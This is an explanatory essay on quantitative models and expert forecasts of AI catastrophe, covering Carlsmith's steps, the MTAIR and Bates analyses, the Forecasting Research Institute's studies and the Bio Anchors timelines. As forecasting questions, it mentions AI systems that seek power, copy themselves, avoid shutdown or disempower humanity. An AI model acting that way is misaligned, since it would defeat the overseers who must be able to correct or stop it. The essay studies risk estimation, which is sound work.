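In 2023 the MTAIR team published an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a modeling program. Users set six sliders, one for each step, and the model multiplies the values. It also includes the estimates of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. The median of the reviewers' results is 9.15%. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept his division of the problem into these steps.

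Users can also turn the reviewers' disagreement into second-order uncertainty. For each step, the model converts the reviewers' probabilities into log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), fits a bell curve to them, and converts the curve back into a distribution between 0 and 1. The distribution for the first step is almost flat, because the reviewers disagreed widely about when such systems would become possible, while the one for the last step is concentrated close to 100%. The model then draws a value from each distribution, multiplies the six values, and repeats this many times.

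About 10% of the results are above 17%, and about 5% are above 27%. But the fitted distribution describes the reviewers poorly, because half the results are below 1%, while half the actual reviewers were above 9.15%. This is probably because the model draws the six values independently, so it can combine one reviewer's optimism about alignment with another's optimism about containment. A real reviewer who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others.

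The last part of the model adds "outside view" arguments, which compare AI catastrophe with broader classes of events or predictions. One is that more intelligent species have displaced less intelligent ones. Others concern how often people have been right about human extinction, the distant future or the effects of a new technology. Users give these arguments a probability and decide how much to weight it relative to Carlsmith's steps.

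These weights can determine a decision. Suppose Carlsmith's steps give 5% and the outside view gives 1%. In a simple weighted average, counting the steps three times as heavily as the outside view gives 4%. That is the break-even probability for the safeguard that costs 2 units and halves the chance of a 100-unit loss. Equal weights give 3%, so the official should not adopt it. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, but no data show which weights are right.

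The participants also found problems with the model's structure. Some takeovers might work through manipulation and economic pressure, without first causing the $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fourth step. They found the third step hard to interpret because safe systems could exist alongside dangerous ones and help people defend themselves, so anyone estimating the later steps has to average over very different situations.

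### Why more uncertainty seems to lower the risk

The team also widened the distributions around Carlsmith's own six values. With no second-order uncertainty, the result is 5%. As the distributions widen, the mean barely changes but the median falls to about 0.75%, even though knowing less about the world doesn't make it safer.

To see why, suppose there are only two steps, and each has a probability that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the other.

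| Values of the two steps | Product | Chance of this combination |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.1 | 0.01 | 25% |
| One 0.1 and one 0.9 | 0.09 | 50% |
| Both 0.9 | 0.81 | 25% |

The median product is 0.09 and the mean is 0.25. If both steps had a probability of exactly 0.5, the product would also be 0.25, so the uncertainty has lowered the median without changing the mean. A low probability for either step makes the product low, however high the other is, because no probability exceeds 1.

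The mean result falls slightly in the Analytica model because the team held each input's median fixed as it widened the distributions. When the team held each input's mean fixed instead, the mean result didn't change.

The mean is the actual probability that both steps happen. If half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, someone who draws two coins at random and tosses each once will get two heads 25% of the time, not 9%.

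An official who minimizes expected cost should therefore use the mean. Suppose the 100-unit loss occurs if both steps happen, and the official can either buy the safeguard or delay the system, which costs 10 units and cuts the risk by 90%. At the median risk of 9%, the safeguard looks best, with an expected cost of 6.5 units against 10.9 for delay. But the real risk is the mean, 25%, at which the safeguard's expected cost is 14.5 units and delay's is 12.5. Choosing by the median would raise the official's expected cost by 2 units.

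The spread still matters for deciding whether to do more research. If the official could learn both probabilities first, the best choice would be no action at 1%, the safeguard at 9% and delay at 81%. The average cost would fall from 12.5 units to about 8, so the information is worth about 4.5 units. If both probabilities were already known to be 0.5, researching them further would have no value.

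### The 1.6% estimate

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Alex Bates, is the best-known argument that second-order uncertainty should make people less worried. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. Respondents estimated the probabilities of six steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents AGI. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which took the value for every step from a randomly chosen respondent.

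The essay's headline estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%. This is the geometric mean of the odds from 5,000 simulations, which one calculates by converting each simulation's probability into odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean of the same simulations is about 9.6%. Roughly half of the simulations gave a probability below 3%, but about 5% of them gave at least 50%, and these account for much of the ordinary mean.

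With a break-even probability of 4%, the official should reject the safeguard if the probability of catastrophe is 1.6% and buy it if it is 9.6%. Bates treats the simulations as possible worlds, each with its own level of risk, so the overall probability of catastrophe is their ordinary mean, 9.6%. Forecasters have good reasons to use the geometric mean of odds, which gives 1.6%, when they combine several people's answers to one question, but it is the wrong average for this decision. Bates is right that the whole distribution is more informative than any average, and says that most precautions that were worth their cost before the essay still are.

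Mixing answers from different people also lowers the ordinary mean. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how far the two factors rise and fall together. If one person says 0.1 for both steps in the earlier example and another says 0.9 for both, their products are 0.01 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.41. Mixing their answers removes the covariance of 0.16 and lowers the mean to 0.25.

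The same thing seems to have happened in the survey. When a reader raised the problem, Bates multiplied each respondent's six answers together and got a mean of about 17.3%, although missing answers may explain part of the difference. Bates argued that the correlations were too small to overturn the main point about the distribution. But for the break-even calculation, the same 42 people's answers can give an estimate of 1.6%, 9.6% or 17.3%, depending on how the analyst combines them.

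### Listing failures or successes

If one lists what must go right, as Soares prefers, second-order uncertainty has the opposite effect on the median. Suppose survival requires two successes. If each has a probability of exactly 0.5, the risk is 75%. If each probability is instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the mean risk is still 75%, but the median chance of survival is 9%, so the median risk rises to 91%.

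Rewording Carlsmith's steps as successes wouldn't do this, because if a catastrophe needs six failures, preventing any one of them still avoids it. Soares makes a different claim, that a single failure could be enough to cause one. This is the same choice between AND and OR that Barrett and Baum left open.

The MTAIR team sees merit in both views. People have survived earlier dangers, including the Cold War, without first meeting a fixed list of conditions, which counts against assuming that survival requires many successes. But if many developers can build a dangerous system and any one of them could cause a catastrophe, preventing most of the failures isn't enough. The team recommends being uncertain about which structure is right. An official who gave equal weight to the two-step examples, with mean risks of 25% and 75%, would use 50%. Using the mean prevents second-order uncertainty from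 distorting the answer, but the official still needs a basis for weighting the two structures.

### Which step to work on

Halving any of Carlsmith's six probabilities halves their product, so the product can't show which step to work on. To choose a step, a funder needs separate estimates of what it would cost to change each one and how likely the work is to succeed.

Suppose two projects cost the same. Alignment research has a 20% chance of halving the probability of the third step, and a containment project is certain to cut the probability of the fifth step by 15%. The research reduces the total risk by 10% on average and containment reduces it by 15%, so the funder should choose containment. If the research had a 40% chance of success, it would reduce the risk by 20% on average and be the better choice. The funder can't tell from Carlsmith's six values whether the chance is 20% or 40%.

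Sensitivity analysis adds information about how far each value could plausibly move. In the example below, which uses Bates's survey, the last column shows how the product for all respondents, 18.7%, changes when one step takes the experts' value and the others stay the same.

| Step, given that someone invents AGI and the earlier steps happen | All respondents | Experts | Product with the experts' value for this step |
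|---|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% | 95.1% | 18.3% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% | 19.4% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% | 20.7% |
| The AI gets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% | 18.9% |
| The AI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% | 24.9% |
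| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 19.5% |

(The averages in the table are geometric means of odds, which is why their product is higher than the 9.6% from the simulations.)

Multiplying the experts' values for all six steps gives 29.6%. The disempowerment step accounts for about 60% of the gap between the two groups, measured by the ratio of their estimates. The best place to start resolving the disagreement is therefore whether people could stop an AI that was trying to take over. The incentives step contributes so little to the gap that discussing it would barely help.

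This is a ranking of what to investigate rather than what to fund, because how uncertain a step is doesn't determine whether it can be changed or how much that would cost. The ranking also depends on the analyst's criterion. In the prize-winning version of the essay, Bates says the best early sign of a low-risk or high-risk world is whether alignment is easy. In another version, the best early sign is whether people could stop an AI that already has substantial resources.

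An analyst can also vary a model's structure. Bates merged some of the steps, leaving four that varied. This made extremely low results rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean. The check was useful, but it doesn't test Soares's objection because the merged version is still a list of failures.

### Building models automatically

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is a newer example of a risk model with invented inputs. It splits the risk into four factors and gives them illustrative values, noting that nobody appeared to have asked experts to estimate them. One set of values gives a risk of 48%, which the paper lists beside the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 50%. Many other sets would give the same total, so the match is not evidence that these four values are right.

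Building a detailed model by hand also takes a long time. In the thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) estimates that formalizing one argument takes 200 to 400 hours of expert work (chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*). Meyer hopes to reduce weeks of work to hours with AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with a conditional probability for each link.

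In the process that the chapter *AMTAIR* describes, a language model first extracts a text's main claims and the causal links between them, and a person can check this structure. The system then generates a question for each probability the network needs and looks for the answers in the text. A yes-or-no claim with three yes-or-no causes needs eight conditional probabilities, far more than most writers provide.

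The system therefore has to fill gaps. In Meyer's simplest example, a text says that people "usually don't run the sprinkler" when it rains, and the network gives the sprinkler a 1% chance of running in rain. Most readers would probably put the chance higher. When the text gives no indication at all, the system assumes as little as possible, which for an isolated yes-or-no claim means 50%. Meyer calls such estimates conservative, but they would give a chain of five unquantified steps a probability of about 3%, and a chain of ten about 0.1%. Describing the same catastrophe in ten steps instead of five could therefore make it look about 30 times less likely.

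Copying errors are another danger, even when people do the work. The thesis's summary of Carlsmith's argument lists different values from his, and they multiply to 6.4% rather than the 5% it states. Comparing the product with the author's stated total is easy and would catch some of these mistakes, but not errors that cancel out.

In the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, Meyer warns that AMTAIR may miss connections that a writer leaves implicit. For example, it may extract one claim about alignment and another about economic incentives without recording that the incentives are supposed to undermine alignment. Meyer recommends expert review and advises against fully automated use. In the *Conclusion*, Meyer says that AMTAIR shows the whole process is feasible, but leaves systematic adversarial testing and empirical validation to future work. For now, the system is better suited to drafting a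 model for an expert to correct than to supplying probabilities for a decision.

*News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) starts from news reports of AI incidents instead of written arguments. Its prototype extracts the type of system, the harm and the people affected, and builds a probabilistic model from these details. A user could ask, for instance, how often reports about hiring software mention discrimination. The probabilities have some basis in events, but they also partly reflect which incidents journalists report. The method also can't supply probabilities for the later steps of Carlsmith's argument.

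### Effects on decisions

No public record appears to show that any of these models changed a grant, a company's plans or a law. In their 2026 review, Jackson and colleagues find that most analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still qualitative and therefore hard to use directly for choosing precautions or setting risk thresholds. They describe newer methods, some of which produce broad risk bands instead of single probabilities, and others that update a Bayesian network as test results arrive. The field has no agreed standard.

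The clearest documented response from a funder is the $25,000 third prize that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, awarded to Bates's essay (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The contest asked for arguments that could change Open Philanthropy's views on AI risk and received 135 entries. The judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays. When a reader asked how much the winners had changed the organization's views, Schukraft replied that they had not moved the judges very much as a group.

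## Expert probabilities of AI catastrophe and the dispute over using them

Most of the numbers in these risk models are people's estimates. Researchers can also ask people directly how likely a catastrophe is, without using a model. Participants in policy debates often cite the answers.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that gave participants incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved others' forecasts.

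No one can reward forecasters in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, so for long-range questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. If all the forecasters work hard on a question and have no better guide to the others' answers, each forecaster's best prediction of those answers is their own honest estimate. The method also rewards forecasters who can guess the consensus without working on the question.

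One question asked for the probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor cite these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind but think governments should not rely on its numbers.

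The AI experts' estimates don't settle the decision for an official whose safeguard has a break-even probability of 4%, since half of the experts put the risk at 3% or less and a quarter put it at 12% or more. The choice of participants may also have affected the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Among the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of questions also affects estimates, at least among people without training. The general public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when researchers asked the question differently.

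When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be, and the experts missed by more. The experts may simply expect technology to change faster, which would explain why they did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology.

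Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. An official therefore can't use the groups' track records to choose between their estimates of 3% and 0.38%. Thirty-eight questions is also a small sample, and the next batch can't be scored until 2030.

### Eight weeks of argument

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, perhaps because they had many subjects to cover and little time for AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project designed to remove those constraints. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarize the other's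 arguments well.

The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

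The two groups' forecasts were closer on some other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the skeptics' median probability was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

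Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to differences in general outlook. The skeptics distrusted arguments with many steps and reasoned from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. No experiment before 2030 seems likely to settle this difference. Of the questions participants considered, the one that would bring the groups closest together was whether testers would discover that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

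However, people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree on policy. One skeptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". This is a break-even argument, and it holds for any precaution whose break-even probability is below 1%.

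### Questions that would move a forecast

The institute also tried to find early warning signs systematically. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave their probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by some earlier date and would change that probability a lot. They picked the best one, said how far it would move their estimate, and repeated the exercise for later dates, assuming that the earlier events had happened. The result is a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network that ends in extinction or survival.

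Question writers turned the interviews into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The team chose a shorter list from these answers and from rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the remaining questions, and 11 worried experts answered some of them.

Let U be extinction and C the event in the question. The team measured how far an answer would move a forecast from p to q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

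D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The value of the question is the average move, weighted by how likely each answer is:

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

Dividing this by the value of learning for certain whether U will happen gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer would remove. A question scores 0% if its answer is irrelevant and 100% if its answer settles whether U will happen.

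One superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or other parts of ordinary life. If that happened, the superforecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10%. If it didn't, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.05% to be consistent. The question scores 25% for this person because the event, though very unlikely, would multiply the estimate by 100.

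The table gives the average scores of some of the leading questions.

| Event | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the world responds ineffectively | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of ordinary life by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers have to disable an expensive AI system that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
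| Investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention, by 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No capable AI system appears to be aligned by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters tended to learn most from questions about visible harm, and the experts from questions about the state of alignment. The new questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular AI questions from public forecasting sites. The ranking within the table is much less reliable, because one person's 25% score produced most of the 3.6% average and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

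People also find conditional forecasts hard. Many superforecasters at first gave answers that contradicted one another, such as a 1% chance of extinction alongside a 20% chance of an event that would raise it to 10%. The last two numbers imply at least a 2% chance of extinction. Their estimates weren't very stable either. Between July 2023 and the following spring, one superforecaster's estimate rose from 1% to 4.2%, which would be enough to justify the safeguard.

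### Moving a forecast without changing a decision

A high score doesn't make a question relevant to a decision. Rosenberg and colleagues show what an informative question looks like by describing two forecasters, each with a question that has a 20% chance of a "yes".

| Forecaster | Current estimate | After "yes" | After "no" | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | About 5% |
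| Skeptical | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% | About 9% |

Both scores are high by the project's standards, but neither question has any value for this decision. Whatever the answers, neither forecaster's estimate crosses 4%, so the worried forecaster should still buy the 2-unit safeguard and the skeptic should still reject it.

The worried forecaster's question becomes valuable if delay is also an option. As in the earlier examples, delay is better than the safeguard when the risk is above 20%. At a risk of 25%, the forecaster would choose delay, but would switch to the safeguard after a "yes", saving 5.5 units. The chance of a "yes" is 20%, so the question is worth about 1.1 units.

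The answer to a question can also change a decision without changing the forecast. In an earlier example, learning whether a safeguard worked was worth 1.4 units. That answer wouldn't change the official's estimate of the risk without the safeguard, so the question would score zero by the institute's measure. McCaslin and colleagues treat their method as only the first stage of a useful forecasting project. A later stage examines which policies would reduce the risk and what they would cost, and an official should probably start with that stage.

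### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly through a panel called LEAP, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey of May and June 2026, which asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. This includes catastrophes far short of extinction, so the answers aren't comparable with the tournament's. The table shows the median expert's estimates.

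| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the experts' estimate is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. This doesn't mean that a policy of slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. A world where progress is slow because the technology has hit a limit differs from one where governments hold it back, and the experts were not asked to distinguish between them.

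To combine the rows into one probability, an official also needs to know how likely each speed of progress is. In the panel's first survey on this, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of events, but it reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The two can differ, since someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents had probably also misread the question. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings stood.

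Experts and superforecasters largely agree about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of extinction from AI to guide government policy. They don't object to making such forecasts as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies may find them helpful. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic, and argue that all three fail for AI.

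A forecaster could estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by counting past cases, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group of similar cases a reference class. Forecasters have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

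A tested theory could make up for the lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused human extinction, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often a large one should occur. AI risk depends on technology and government, for which no comparable theory exists.

That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster might defend with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a record would not show whether the forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better on the usual logarithmic score.

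The number is so large because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. A test made up entirely of rare events would be much quicker. If 300 unrelated events each had a 1% chance, the probability that none of them happened would be only about 5%, so a few hundred questions could expose someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. The harder problem is that those questions would have to cover other subjects, such as dam failures, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI.

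They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that happens, so someone with only a rough range in mind has reason to report a number toward its upper end. But the score rewards reporting the mean of that range, as they acknowledge in the essay's notes, and an official who minimizes expected loss needs the mean.

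They also argue, on political grounds, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricted the open release of AI models, for instance, would heavily burden particular companies and researchers, and would owe them a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. They reject restrictions on AI development and recommend policies that help across the range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible.

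### Replies

Aryeh Englander, whose procedure for deciding how finely to estimate a risk appeared earlier, replied in a comment on the essay. Englander accepted that the forecasts are unreliable but argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, there is also little basis for confidence in the essay's claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Englander agreed that policies should do good on balance if the risk is negligible, but added that they should also do so if it is high.

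Molly Hickman, who worked on the institute's studies before joining the forecasting site Metaculus, argued that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. The word "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one. Numbers also let people track how opinion changes. While news reports contradicted one another, Metaculus users raised their estimate of the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022. The invasion began on February 24.

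That is a good defense of forecasting, but extinction forecasts can't be checked within months, as forecasts about the war could. Hickman also suggested giving more credence to people who have been right about AI progress. The tournament's follow-up later found no link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk, which weakens this suggestion.

Her best point for an official is that the exact probability matters less than finding the precursors of catastrophe and deciding how much risk is acceptable. An example in the essay of what happens without that decision is Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

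Another reader of the essay raised a problem that affects both sides. An official deciding on a precaution needs the probability of catastrophe without it, but forecasters usually estimate what will happen after people have responded to the danger. An astronomer who was sure we could deflect any asteroid would put the risk near zero, but that estimate would not justify cancelling the deflection program. In the institute's discussions, three people similarly lowered their estimates because policymakers had begun to pay attention. If officials relaxed because of the lower estimates, the reason for lowering them would disappear. Researchers can ask for the risk with and without a particular measure, although such conditional forecasts have their own difficulties. The reader therefore went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI policy.

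The two sides have moved a little closer since 2024. Narayanan co-authored *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. His participation is consistent with the essay, which supports forecasting AI milestones and economic effects because events can show who was right.

### A cheap precaution and a costly one

The medians from the eight-week project, 0.12% and 20%, allow a fair test of both positions. Suppose a catastrophe costs 100 units. The official can do nothing, require companies to report serious incidents (which costs 0.005 units and removes a tenth of the risk), buy the safeguard, or delay the system. The last column shows how much weight the official must give the worried group's estimate for each measure to be better than doing nothing.

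| Option | Expected cost at 0.12% | Expected cost at 20% | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.12 | 20 | – |
| Reporting rule | 0.113 | 18.005 | None |
| Safeguard | 2.06 | 12 | 20% |
| Delay | 10.01 | 12 | 55% |

The reporting rule passes under either estimate, so the official can adopt it without deciding who is right, and the unreliability of the forecasts does no harm here. Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter test: a policy should be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. If the risk were one in a million, preventing catastrophe would not be enough to justify the rule. The rule could still pass by preventing some of the smaller disasters that experts and superforecasters both expect, and the official could then defend it without mentioning extinction.

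Their objection is much stronger when applied to delay. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the official has to be at least 55% confident in the worried group. No track record, theory or reference class supports confidence that high, but nothing supports lower confidence either, so Englander is right to reply that refusing to act is also a bet on a disputed probability. Wrongly rejecting delay loses 8 units in expectation and wrongly adopting it loses about 9.9, so the size of the possible mistakes barely favors either choice.

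The appeal to public justification favors opponents of restrictions only if people who would lose from a restriction deserve an explanation and people exposed to the risk do not. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is reasonable for ordinary regulation, where a government can correct its mistakes, but harder to defend when the risk is extinction, since someone who believes the 20% estimate could just as reasonably object to a government that lets companies take the risk.

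The official could instead choose the safeguard, which lies between the extremes. At 20%, its losses are no greater than those from delay, and at 0.12% it wastes only about 2 units. Choosing it also requires far less confidence in the worried group, although 20% is still a judgment the official would have to defend in public.

A burdensome measure is easier to justify if it takes effect only after evidence appears. The skeptics in the eight-week project distrusted theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. In a separate study of biological risks by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. If a restriction were worthwhile only when the annual risk exceeded 1%, a government could pass it now and have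 it take effect when tests found those capabilities. The 1.5% would still be a judgment whose accuracy nobody had scored, but the government could cite the test result when explaining the restriction to the people it burdened.

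## Forecasts of AI progress compared with events

A government can pass a restriction that takes effect only when tests find a dangerous capability, without predicting when that will happen. But a research program that takes years has to start long before the capability appears, so its funder needs some idea of when advanced AI will arrive. Forecasts of that date are easier to check than probabilities of catastrophe, because people can compare the forecasts' short-term predictions with events.

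Suppose a funder can fund only one of two safety projects. The slow one produces 10 units of benefit if advanced AI is more than five years away and none otherwise. The fast one produces 4 units regardless of when advanced AI arrives. If p is the chance that advanced AI is more than five years away, the slow project produces 10 × p units on average, so it is better only if p is above 40%.

A better forecast is most useful to a funder near that break-even point. Learning whether AI is more than five years away would raise the expected payoff from 4 units to 6.4 at 40%, but only from 9 to 9.4 at 90%.

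### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone would build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her report gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra compared the computation developers would need to train such a system with the amount they could afford. She estimated the requirement as a weighted average of several biological "anchors". Some start from the computing power of a human brain, and one from all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. She then projected the "effective compute" developers could afford, which counts both the growing amount of computation and the algorithms that make better use of it. The forecast date is when affordable effective compute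 reaches the requirement.

A simplified version needs only two numbers. If developers need G times as much effective compute as they have, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

ln(G) / ln(g)

At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, closing a trillionfold gap takes about 22 years. If the anchors are wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than two years.

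### Two views of the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the whole approach was mistaken. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that forecasters can graph only the available computing power. Nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, which is roughly the power a human brain uses, and he considers the brain's computation equally irrelevant because an AI system would use computation in a very different way.

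His best evidence is a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec estimated that a brain performs 10 trillion operations per second, and predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010 and that human-level AI would follow at about that time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had explained Cotra's method in *Forecasting transformative AI* on Cold Takes. He agreed that developers would probably not build AI the way the method assumes. He thought it could still bound the date, though not pinpoint it, because once developers can afford to train a huge system by brute force, someone will probably have built transformative AI that way or found a cheaper way. He put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036.

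This is an a fortiori argument like those Hodges described, and it works only if brute force would eventually succeed, which Yudkowsky doubted. Even if it would, the argument gives a rough latest date for AI's arrival, but the case for the slow project depends on a good chance that AI will not arrive within five years. A funder who chose that project because of Cotra's median of 2052 would be using the method to pinpoint the date.

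### What went wrong with the 2052 estimate

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a comparison by John Crox with data from the research group Epoch. Effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, rather than the forecast 3.6. Cotra had roughly predicted the growth in spending and the fall in prices, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

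Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image-recognition systems, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this, partly because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow benchmark than on a broad task. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast.

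The table applies the simplified formula to a trillionfold gap in 2020.

| Assumption about algorithms and computing power | Yearly growth in effective compute | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's expectations | 3.6 times | 2042 |
| The image study's rate, without her adjustment | 4.7 times | 2038 |
| The later estimate for algorithms only | 8.3 times | 2033 |
| The later estimates for everything | 10.7 times | 2032 |

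Crox made the same corrections to a more detailed successor by Tom Davidson and got 2030.

Cotra also tested other assumptions. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her conservative, best-guess and aggressive medians as 2090, 2050 and 2040. Even the aggressive version gives a 55% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2036. A funder choosing today would therefore pick the slow project under all three, and might conclude that the choice was safe. This sensitivity analysis failed because its ranges were too narrow. With a median of 2030, the chance of waiting more than five years is below half and could easily be below 40%.

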